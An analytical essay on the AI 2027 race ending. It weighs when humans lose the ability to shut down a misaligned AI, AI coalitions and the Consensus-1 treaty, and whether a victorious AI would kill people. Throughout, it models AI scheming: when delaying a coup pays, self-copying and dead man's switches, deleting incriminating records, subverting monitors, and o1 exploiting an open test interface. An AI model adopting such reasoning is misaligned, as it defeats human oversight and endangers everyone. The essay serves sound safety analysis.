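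The idea goes back to an essay by Kokotajlo (2020), *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He wrote it because people planning careers in AI safety kept asking how long they had. Work that takes ten years to pay off is no use if it is too late after five. What matters to these people, he argues, is the day they lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk, which may come years before an AI governs anything. He gives three examples:

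- A company has a superhuman AI locked in its lab and nobody knows how to align it. Other groups will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and make so much money that it becomes politically impossible to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions.
- AI persuasion tools make politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously, although the AIs can't do much else.

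No AI has seized power in any of these cases. Kokotajlo also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that people should focus on when they can still act, not on when the catastrophe happens. Kokotajlo adds that influence might disappear over several years rather than in one day, and that this may already have started.

His definition concerns only the people trying to reduce AI risk. They could lose all their influence while a president who has never listened to them could still order a shutdown. The race ending could therefore meet his definition before humans lose the ability to reverse course.

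### Could humans still pull the plug?

In its chapter on December 2027, the AI Futures Project writes that this was probably the last month in which humans had "any plausible chance" of controlling their future. It also writes that Agent-5 decides against a coup because humans could still likely "pull the plug" if they tried. These claims seem to conflict, because if humans could switch Agent-5 off in December, it is hard to see why they couldn't do so in January.

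The claims fit together because stopping an AI takes more than the physical means to do it:

- Ability: people can cut the power or seize the chips, and the AI can't prevent it or carry on elsewhere.
- Knowledge: the people who could give the order have good reason to think the AI is dangerous.
- Will: having seen the danger, they agree to act despite the cost.

For a shutdown to succeed, the Oversight Committee must see the danger, it must then decide to act, and the shutdown must work. The chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. Suppose those chances are 70%, 60% and 95% in October 2027. The chance of a successful shutdown is then about 40%. If they are 5%, 30% and 80% in December, it is 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the chance of success could fall more than thirtyfold while the off switch still works nearly as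 well as before.

In the scenario, humans have a way to shut the AI down but lack the other things they would need to reverse course. In August 2027, according to the AI Futures Project, government and OpenBrain officials agree on an emergency system for shutting down any datacentre where someone detects something suspicious. The system never comes up again in the story, even when OpenBrain's probes flag Agent-4 a month later. From November, Agent-5 controls most of the evidence that could trigger a shutdown.

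Humans probably lose the ability to reverse course around the end of December 2027, though the exact month is a guess and no single event marks the change. In the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence that month, just as top officials begin to rely on Agent-5, so the chance that anyone will both notice the danger and act on it falls quickly.

### Six dates compared

The table answers the same questions for six moments in the race ending. AI 2027 describes who is in charge and what they believe, but gives less detail about what people would lose in a shutdown, so the last column is mostly inference. The answers about whether a shutdown would work in 2028 are also mostly inference.

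| Date | Who could order a shutdown? | Would they see a reason? | Would it work? | What would it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee or the President | Yes, but the evidence is circumstantial | Yes | The two-month lead over DeepCent |
| December 2027 | The same people | Hardly any would, since nothing bad has happened | Probably | The lead over China, popular new products and the officials' favourite adviser |
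| Mid-2028 | The same people, on paper | Very few, and others laugh at the sceptics | Perhaps, if people cut the power by force | A severe recession |
| End of 2028 | The President, with commanders who still control their own forces | Very few, and most fear China more | Unlikely, though the AI still needs human workers | The recession, plus weaker defences during an arms race |
| Late 2029 | The US and Chinese governments together | They know the AI could overpower them, but trust it more each week | Almost certainly not | The income most people live on, and possibly a war with the robots |
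| Mid-2030 | Nobody in time | Yes, once people start dying | No | Almost nothing that people aren't already losing |

The number of people who have to cooperate to reverse course also grows. In October 2027 two switched votes are enough. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, so an order typed into a computer may do nothing. Someone would have to send people to datacentres all over the country and plan it without using any system that Agent-5 can read. By late 2029 even two armies acting together would probably lose.

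The scenario tests only the October row, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain does shut Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain has lost its lead by December, but it survives and still has far more computing power than DeepCent.

Different definitions of losing control select different dates:

- Kokotajlo's 2020 definition points to October 2027. After the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, the worried researchers can only hope that they were wrong or that the quick fixes worked.
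- The end of any realistic chance falls around the end of December 2027, when knowledge and will have almost gone.
- The loss of the ordinary off switch comes by mid-2028, when Agent-5 controls the computers and has completely subverted the monitoring.
- The loss of physical ability comes later, probably between the end of 2028 and late 2029, when robots and weapons make resistance hopeless.
- Open takeover comes only in 2030. Early that year Consensus-1 still asks for permission to expand.

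The AI Futures Project titles its last chapter "2030: Takeover", and Luisa Rodriguez, introducing Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, also refers to "AI takeover by 2030". Both fit the December 2027 date, because an AI can be certain to win long before it openly rules. In the race ending, the AI kills humans almost as soon as it stops asking for their permission, so it never openly rules them for long.

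### What research says about stopping a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the policy research organisation RAND, looks at last resorts. It covers three things the United States might do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Nobody knows how well this would work, since buildings shield the equipment inside them. It could also wreck the power grid that people depend on and lead other countries to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
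- Shutting down the internet could make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. But the network has too many alternative routes for a complete shutdown, and losing it would hurt people without destroying the AI.
- Specialised AIs could hunt the rogue one or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, but it is highly speculative, and an AI with enough freedom to win might itself escape control.

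Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't offer a reliable solution, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore extremely important. He describes the paper as preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to datacentres.

The paper therefore applies better to the bottom rows of the table than to the top ones. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which Agent-5 can't do in 2027. In December of that year, Agent-5 also runs mainly in OpenBrain's datacentres, whose locations are known. The paper supports the claim that shutdown gets much harder once an AI has spread, but it doesn't show that humans would already be helpless in December 2027.

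Even a local shutdown involves more than pulling a single plug. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them. OpenBrain's datacentres are similarly spread across the United States.

AI companies were working on the problem by September 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI's models had escaped their controls and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The office of US Representative Ted Lieu says in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI has since set up an AI to read the models' written reasoning and alert staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.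 OpenAI told Axios that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A rule like this might have changed the race ending. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running because nobody can prove the alarms are real. Under OpenAI's rule, the activity stops unless somebody can show the alarm is false. But OpenAI's monitor has to be able to read a model's reasoning, and Agent-4 doesn't reason in English. A company that had several false alarms a day might also relax the rule.

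Detection is far from reliable even with current models. Anthropic tested its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. The system caught eight of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, so that an AI would lose its computing power if someone withdrew permission. Every country with advanced chips would have to cooperate, and designers would have to make the existing technology much harder to defeat. Licences would help humans shut down an AI but wouldn't help them recognise that they needed to, so officials who trusted Agent-5 would keep renewing them.

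Even after an obvious attack, it can be hard to identify who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acted as the president's top national security advisers during a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, set about a week later, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In the race ending, officials have no attack to investigate until mid-2030.

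### Do slow factories leave time to notice?

In comments for MIRI, Harms also puts the loss of control at the end of 2027 or earlier. Harms thinks the game is "basically over" as soon as Agent-5 can influence the people who are supposed to control it, which would happen in November. From then on, Agent-5 can affect what they know and what they want, so it matters much less that the switch still works.

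Tom Davidson is more hopeful because he expects the physical side of a takeover to be slow. Kokotajlo had argued that an AI loyal to humans would probably lose if it were six months behind the misaligned ones. Davidson answered that a six-month delay seemed fine, since building infrastructure and taking over would take several years. He was discussing whether a friendly AI could catch up, but if the misaligned AIs need several years, people also have longer to find out what is going on.

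How much this helps depends on how likely they are to find out each month. With a 1% chance each month of an exposure that leads to a shutdown, the total chance over the 30 months from December 2027 to mid-2030 is about 26%. If the AI needed seven years to become independent of people, the total would be about 57%. With a monthly chance of 0.1%, the totals would be about 3% and 8%.

Kokotajlo's doubt that ambiguous evidence would convince enough people applies here too. He compares OpenBrain's employees with the public today, who don't want OpenAI to gain huge unaccountable power. Critics can point to reforms OpenAI hasn't made, but most people can't tell whether the omission is reasonable or a bad sign.

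Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, objected that the comparison understates the employees' power. He argued that if everyone at OpenBrain pressed its AIs to work on defences, this would be less like a few charities criticising OpenAI and more like the US government and most of civil society criticising it together. In response, Kokotajlo made his concession about a company where everyone distrusts Agent-5, but he expects OpenBrain's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to suspect it.

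Harms has the better argument about the story as written. Governments and investors asked for the factories and weapons of 2028, so they don't look suspicious, and several years of watching construction wouldn't reveal much. Davidson's point is stronger if the build-up takes until the 2030s, as the evidence on robot production suggests it might. More time allows for more whistleblowers, changes of government and mistakes by the AI. But it only keeps humans physically able to reverse course, and somebody would still have to find evidence clear enough to convince people who like and depend on the system.

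### Why the AI waits

Agent-5's preference for reliability over speed matters most in December 2027, when a coup would be risky. The AI Futures Project notes that humans still have more physical power at that point, including nuclear weapons, and might stop Agent-5 permanently or set it back a long way.

Suppose Agent-5 loses a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space for each year it delays. By waiting 30 months it would lose 2.5 billionths, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one in a million.

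The bigger cost of waiting is the risk of getting caught. The scenario implies that a coup in December 2027 would probably fail, so give it a 40% chance of success, and give a betrayal in mid-2030 a 99% chance. If h is the monthly risk that humans discover the plan and shut Agent-5 down, waiting is better as long as

0.99 × (1 − h)^30 > 0.40

This is true if h is below about 3%. If the AI had to wait seven years, the exponent would be 84 and the limit would fall to about 1.1%.

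So it makes sense for Agent-5 to wait only if it thinks humans are unlikely to use their off switch. In AI 2027, the risk of a shutdown also falls over time as people's trust in the AI grows. That helps explain why Consensus-1 keeps waiting in late 2029, when everyone already knows it could overpower them. Waiting makes its victory more certain and has almost no downside.

Slower factories could change this calculation. With a 1% monthly risk of exposure and a seven-year wait, Agent-5's chance of success is about 43%, barely better than the 40% for an immediate coup. If the risk were slightly higher, an immediate coup would be the better choice, and humans would probably defeat it.

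Harms doubts that a misaligned AI would stay in its datacentre while the US government still had a kill switch, because it would have read AI 2027 and seen how Agent-4 gets shut down in the slowdown ending. Harms expects AIs at Agent-4's level to copy themselves to other computers and set up dead man's switches that would trigger some kind of retaliation if anyone shut the AIs down. If a scandal led to a shutdown anyway, Harms expects Agent-4 to campaign for legal personhood and find a country willing to host it in return for its help.

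The AI Futures Project answers that an escape attempt would risk the trust Agent-4 needs to design Agent-5. This is more convincing for December than for October. Hardly anyone wants to shut the AI down in December, but in October four out of ten committee members do, and a vote that close gives the AI good reason to want a backup.

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes another case in which an AI might flee early. If its developers will soon replace it and it isn't sure it can secretly make its successor share its goals, the AI may judge that fleeing is safer than waiting. In the essay's story, the developers realise what has happened and several employees tell the public.

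Escape would make an AI harder to switch off, but if anyone noticed, it would also give humans the proof of misalignment that OpenBrain's safety team never had. Whether they would be better off depends on how quickly they found the copies. They might find most of the copies after four days, but after four months they could face the kind of AI that Vermeer found no reliable way to stop.

The argument for waiting also depends on what the AI wants. Agent-5 has a long-term goal that more resources will always help with, so a delay of a few years hardly matters to it. An AI that cared mainly about something it could get soon, such as a high score on its current task, would gain little from waiting years. It might try something reckless while humans could still stop it, giving them the clear warning that nobody gets in the race ending.

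## The joint US–Chinese successor and the absence of a rival AI

By 2029 hardly any human can stop Agent-5, but DeepCent-2 might still be able to. It has its own datacentres, factories and weapons, and it knows what Agent-5 is doing. The 2029 treaty removes this threat to Agent-5 by replacing both AIs with one.

### What the treaty does for the AIs

The public sees a peace deal that ends the arms build-up. Its central term, proposed by the AIs, is the switch to Consensus-1, which is supposedly designed to help both nations flourish. International monitors watch the United States replace every chip that runs Agent-5, and China does the same with the chips that run its own AI.

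Consensus-1 actually serves the two AIs that designed it, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart. The AI Futures Project notes that Agent-5 works for Agent-4, so Consensus-1 ultimately serves Agent-4 and the Chinese AI.

The two sides' AIs have been helping each other since early 2028, so the treaty does not cause them to turn against people. But their secret alliance could break down if either AI became strong enough to attack the other, or exposed the other to save itself. Once Consensus-1 has replaced them both, no rival AI remains that could attack or expose it.

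The replacement is gradual, which protects each AI from being cheated partway through. If Agent-5 broke the agreement when 30% of the chips on each side already ran Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of China's at the same time. Secret datacentres wouldn't help much, because Consensus-1 would hunt for them as soon as it ran most of the country's chips.

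Human monitors can't check Consensus-1's goals, although they can count chips. The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a company's Spec can also align one to a treaty. In the race ending, only the AIs know how to align a superintelligence, so only they get a binding treaty.

### Could two misaligned AIs agree on a successor?

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could agree on a joint successor. If Agent-5 is much smarter than DeepCent-2, it could hide something in the design that DeepCent-2 would never find. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't spot a bad car will pay so little that owners of good ones won't sell. DeepCent-2 might likewise demand more than Agent-5 would give. Combining the two AIs' goals could also be very hard, because an AI's values may be mixed in with everything else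 it has learned. Gatlen guesses, based on intuition, that there is a 90% chance Agent-5 would need over a year to extract its own values accurately.

Replacing the chips gradually stops an AI from backing out but not from rigging the design, so it doesn't answer the first objection. The second objection looks less serious for Agent-5, which Agent-4 built around a single goal. Harms, writing for MIRI, thinks superintelligences could probably design a successor that divides resources fairly, and that they would see open war as wasteful.

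Gatlen suggests a lottery might be simpler. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs 50% of the time, while Agent-5 would win 40% of the time and DeepCent-2 10%. If they drew lots at odds of 80 to 20 and deleted the loser, each would double its chance of surviving. But someone would have to enforce the result, and as Gatlen points out, no stronger third party exists.

Which arrangement the AIs choose makes little difference to humans. If Agent-5 rigged Consensus-1's design, DeepCent-2 would lose its share of the universe, but Consensus-1 would still have no use for people. The lottery also leaves one misaligned AI in charge. Gatlen's doubts matter for human survival only if the AIs fight or one of them asks humans for help.

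### Buterin's argument for a second-strongest AI

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings to protect people from an attack. He thinks defence is unrealistic only when one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread and worries about the common view that the only safe path is to build one dominant, aligned AI.

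His argument depends on three conditions:

- Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control are in charge of physical security.
- Consensus-1 can't immediately hack everyone's defences.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

The defences wouldn't have to be perfect. Buterin expects that an AI in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing.

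Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence with a technology company behind it could block any particular method of attack, but he doesn't expect such an AI to exist. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, until nearly all new technology comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs. By then the second-strongest AI is DeepCent-2, which is also working against humans.

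Kokotajlo worries that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, and Davidson replies that building things takes years. They have different kinds of lead in mind. In the six months to mid-2028, the copies of Agent-5 experience the equivalent of a century, so an AI that far behind could face attacks it had never thought of. Its factories would lag much less. If robot production doubles every seven or eight months, a six-month head start gives the leader only about 1.7 times as many robots. Davidson's argument works well if defence mostly means mass-producing known designs, while Kokotajlo's works better if the attacker can invent something new or sabotage the defences.

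The figure of 1.7 also assumes that the aligned AI has factories. An aligned AI that belonged to a university, with no special economic zone and no government allies, would have almost none. Surviving the first attack would also not be enough to win. In Kokotajlo's example, a France whose power grid and networks could resist superintelligent hacking would still have to beat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

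Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. Harms and Gatlen both expect a closer race than the one in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's rivals start three to nine months behind. Gatlen finds it inconsistent that DeepCent keeps up when companies like Google DeepMind don't. The story gives DeepCent a stolen copy of Agent-2 and the pooled resources of China's other AI companies, but a close American race still seems at least as plausible.

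Even in a close race, at least one company would have to align its AI, and Kokotajlo thinks the extra work would set that company back by more than three months. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, adds that even hundreds of leading companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%, but if they all made the same mistakes, it would stay at 20%.

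### Would a misaligned AI side with humans?

If there are several superintelligences and all are misaligned, Lukas Finnveden expects them to overthrow humanity together and divide the resources. A commenter called GideonF is less sure, because one of three such AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of all future resources.

The humans' offer of 80% of the resources is less attractive than it looks. Suppose joining the other AIs is certain to work and gives each AI a third of the resources. Siding with humans is then the better choice only if the AI has more than a 42% chance of winning with their help. If the AI also thinks humans are only 50% likely to keep their promise, it needs more than an 83% chance of winning.

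Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks such a bargain would be worthless to humans because they couldn't enforce it and the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. If they asked for tools to check that it was complying, it would give them tools with hidden flaws. This is a good reason not to rely on such an ally, but it doesn't show that the AI would refuse the alliance. An AI that planned to betray its allies would have even more reason to join them, because it could hope for everything instead of 80%.

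Davidson points out that an AI could also inform on the others. People wouldn't have to trust an informer that gave them evidence they could check, such as proof that another AI had tried to copy itself out of its datacentre. He also thinks humans are in some ways better placed to make credible promises, because they have legal institutions they want to preserve, whereas AIs plotting a coup are asking each other for trust while lying to everyone else. And some AIs might get little benefit from resources beyond a certain amount, so a few people could pay such an AI enough without the agreement of all humanity.

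Finnveden favours making such offers, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that humans would make them, even if the offers could prevent a takeover. He expects AIs to make sure that each keeps some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they don't have to rely on promises. He also thinks that, beyond some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't judge which AIs were misaligned. Davidson's point about AIs that would settle for a small share has another weakness. Agent-5 could easily give DeepCent-2 such a share too, so DeepCent-2's decision would depend on whose promise was more reliable.

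The slowdown ending shows how governments might respond if one AI accused another of being misaligned. In that ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned and strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be. According to the AI Futures Project, American diplomats tell China that they can prove it if they get access to the model, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. If DeepCent-2 had accused Agent-5 in early 2028, American officials would have had just as much reason to suspect a trick, and Chinese officials might have started to doubt DeepCent-2. An accusation from a second American AI would have been harder to dismiss.

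### If the deal failed, or China had no AI

If the AIs couldn't agree on Consensus-1, they might continue their informal alliance, which wouldn't help people. If they fought and one won, the winner would be misaligned and have no rival, though the war might have weakened it. Humans could regain control if the AIs destroyed each other, but a war with the weapons of 2029 could kill a large part of humanity. A long stand-off would probably be better for people, because each AI might need its own country's support and either could make a mistake that exposed it. So a failed deal might save humanity, but only with a lot of luck.

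If China had no advanced AI, Agent-5 wouldn't need the treaty or Consensus-1, because there would be no rival AI to remove. It would have to deal with a Chinese government that had nuclear weapons and no misaligned adviser, which might well be harder than bargaining with DeepCent-2. But Agent-5 could offer China its services, as it did in Washington, or wait until its robots and interceptors were good enough. The absence of a Chinese rival AI would probably delay extinction rather than prevent it, leaving aside how it would affect the decisions of 2027.

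### If one rival were aligned

An aligned rival threatens the outcome much more directly. The AI Futures Project explored this case in the scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (January 2026). In it, OpenBrain has two American competitors that start 2027 only a month behind. They later merge, and their AI, Elara-3, is aligned.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy. In China it allies with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. After the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, Agent-4 spreads its code across the internet, and more than a dozen governments start to use it. The two misaligned AIs gain control of weapons, but they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, because the United States has far more computing power.

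The three AIs negotiate a deal that gives half of space to the Chinese AI and a quarter to Agent-4, while Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The AIs design their own Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and humanity survives.

The misaligned AIs team up in this story, as Finnveden would expect. Neither can seize power alone, so each has a reason to stay loyal. People survive because attacking Elara-3 would probably fail. Elara-3 benefits from human support and from telling the truth about its goals, while its opponents can break laws and hurt people without permission.

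*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* doesn't isolate the effect of one aligned rival, because it also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in AI 2027. Its main author is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo calls its events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He adds that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

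Humans also survive in the slowdown ending, where an aligned Safer-4 faces a misaligned DeepCent-2. But the aligned AI is nowhere near six months behind in either story, so neither settles the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson.

An aligned rival also has to convince people that it is the aligned one. In the 2026 scenario, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week. Agent-4 deletes the most incriminating records of its own behaviour and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human experts find the results ambiguous, and the President shuts Agent-4 down because it is "more likely than not" misaligned. If Agent-4 had been a little more convincing, he might have shut down Elara-3 instead.

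## Whether the AI would kill people or let some live

No AI in the race ending is on the humans' side, so their survival in 2030 depends on Consensus-1's goals. An AI can control the world without killing anyone, so the claim that everyone dies needs a separate argument, even if every earlier step is correct.

AI 2027 gives only half a sentence to why Consensus-1 kills people. For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment".

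### Threats, land and side effects

An AI that has nothing against people could still kill them for three reasons:

- Threat: people might switch it off, attack it or build a rival.
- Land and resources: people take up space, materials and energy that it wants for something else.
- Side effects: its industry makes Earth unliveable, and people die even though the AI never tried to kill them.

By mid-2030 in the story, humans pose almost no threat to the AIs, since humans would lose a fight and most wouldn't even resist. In the discussion under his essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly says he thinks killing people at the end of AI 2027 hardly improved the AIs' prospects. Killing them earlier would have risked a stronger human response, while the AIs could keep gaining power by waiting.

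People might still threaten the AI by building another superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that those who have built one could do it again, and that taking humanity apart would be easier than making everything secure against whatever they built next. This is a serious worry for an AI in 2027, but in 2030 people would have to find the chips and electricity for a secret project in a world that Consensus-1 largely runs. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could get the risk of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

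An AI that didn't care about people could kill everyone through the side effects of its industrial growth, but probably not by mid-2030. Suppose the robot economy used as much energy as humanity does now, about 20 terawatts, got it from a source that adds heat to the planet, such as nuclear fusion, and doubled in size every year. After ten years, its waste heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, before counting further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour. But Consensus-1 kills people on purpose in 2030, after three months of building around them, so its motive has to be land and resources.

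### The argument in three premises

The argument that Consensus-1 would kill people for their land has three premises:

1. It gives no weight to human lives.
2. Sparing people would cost it something.
3. Nothing else, such as the hope of a trade, gives it a reason to spare them.

If all three are true, people die however low the cost is. Let c be the cost of sparing them, as a share of all the resources the AI could ever reach. Let w be the share it would give up because it cares about people, and t the share it would give up for any other reason. It spares them if

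w + t > c

If w and t are both zero, a cost of one trillionth is enough for the AI to kill everyone, but at that cost a w of two trillionths is enough to save them.

Soares and Christiano largely agree about this. Soares's essay is about an AI that is truly indifferent to people, and Christiano mainly objects that an AI is unlikely to be quite that indifferent.

The second premise also requires an AI that always wants more. An AI content with a few power stations would have no use for anyone's land. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers that companies train their AIs to persist at hard problems and would replace one that didn't try hard. He gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model o1. The target program in one hacking exercise had failed to start, so o1 found an interface that the testers had left open by mistake and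 used it to start a new copy of the program that revealed the answer. Persisting at a task isn't the same as wanting unlimited resources, but Agent-4 in AI 2027 wants to keep doing research, and more computing power always helps with that.

### What sparing people would cost

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. This is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, or πR² / 4πd², where R is 6,371 km and d is 150 million km. So even an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that tiny share of the energy. Keeping only the people alive would take even less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, which makes 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, though growing their food would take far more.

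Soares points out that the AI can get energy from both the Sun and life on Earth. He recalls that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would give the AI a small gain, equivalent to about ten days' sunlight.

Sparing people would probably set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. An AI that has to keep Earth habitable can't build as fast, and while it waits, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of its reach. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

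He imagines a fairly grim kind of survival. The AI builds at full speed until it can make shelters, pauses while it moves everyone inside, then resumes building, perhaps boiling the oceans. Leaving Earth in good condition would take longer, probably less than a year and at most about three. He thinks even this would reduce the AI's eventual resources by only about a billionth.

The doubling times in AI 2027 allow a rough estimate of how much leaving land to people would delay Consensus-1's growth. If its economy doubled every year, leaving people a tenth of the land would set it back by about eight weeks, the time it takes to grow enough to make up the difference. Leaving them half the land would set it back by a year. These figures ignore the oceans, where much of the robot economy already is.

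The AI Futures Project's own footnotes also suggest that the AI would lose little by letting people live. One says that Agent-5 loses little by colonising space later. Another says that if Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve the planet and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. Consensus-1 can't mine Mercury until it has built rockets on Earth, but it already has the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean to build them in.

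So the second premise is barely true. But a small share of an enormous total can still be a lot. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy. Another assumes that keeping one person comfortable takes eight tonnes of matter, which the AI could otherwise turn into a computer almost as powerful as physics allows. For each second it kept that person alive, the AI would forgo about as much computation as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. Agent-4 wants computing power for its research, so it might see this as a real loss.

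### Why a patient AI might not build around people

By mid-2030 the AIs have already waited 30 months, so it seems odd that they would kill eight billion people to avoid waiting another month. If a year of delay reduces their eventual resources by a billionth, taking another month to move people into shelters would reduce them by less than a tenth of a billionth.

But the AIs waited because waiting made them more likely to win. Once they have won, building around people gains them nothing unless they care about people or have some other reason to keep them. A company may spend years testing a product for safety and still not give the cost of one more week of testing to charity. So the AIs' patience is evidence that they could easily spare people, but not that they would want to.

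Its patience does rule out some other explanations for the deaths. Greenblatt lists three cases in which an AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them:

- It is so impatient that even a month's delay is expensive.
- It is in an industrial race with other AIs and would fall behind.
- It makes a mistake, or never gets round to such a minor priority.

Consensus-1 is patient and has no rival. It might still neglect a minor priority, but it is unusually careful and has plenty of spare attention. If it cared about people even slightly, it would probably let them live, so the killing in AI 2027 depends almost entirely on the first and third premises.

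Christiano's list of the main reasons an AI would kill people leads to a similar result. He thinks the most likely reason is a conflict between AIs, in which an AI that stopped to protect people could lose. Another is that the AI might be too weak to win without killing people. Neither reason applies to Consensus-1 in 2030. The last is that an AI might have goals that are incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant datacentre.

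That last reason fits AI 2027 better than the word "impediment" does. By 2035, datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover Earth's surface, which the AI Futures Project calls Agent-4's version of utopia. If Agent-4 wanted to build them on Earth rather than Mercury, people would be in the way even if there were plenty of room elsewhere. But the scenario never establishes that Agent-4 has this preference, and the footnote about Mercury leaves the question open.

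### Would it care a little?

Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI would care slightly about people to 50%, but not to 10%.

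Soares thinks that getting a superintelligence to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something similar to humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and get rid of the originals. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so might change nature a great deal.

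In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano objected that people don't normally help others this way, since someone who finds that a weaker creature hates their help will usually try something else. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, and that most of them wouldn't leave humans alive and well. But he moved a little towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and change them instead of killing them.

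AI 2027 follows Soares here, since in its last scene engineered human-like creatures satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. Training has left the AI with a drive for human approval, but it gets that approval from these creatures because they are more convenient than people.

Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject is an analogy with the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. Earth gets as small a share of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. This is a good reply to people who think AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. It doesn't answer Christiano, because Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he cared about slightly. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but says that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants one.

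Slight concern can also take different forms. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay describes a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI that valued people this way would always choose some other use of a galaxy over them. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, in which the AI wouldn't destroy people who already exist just because something better could replace them. He argues that most people wouldn't kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy, even if they would never have created that species themselves.

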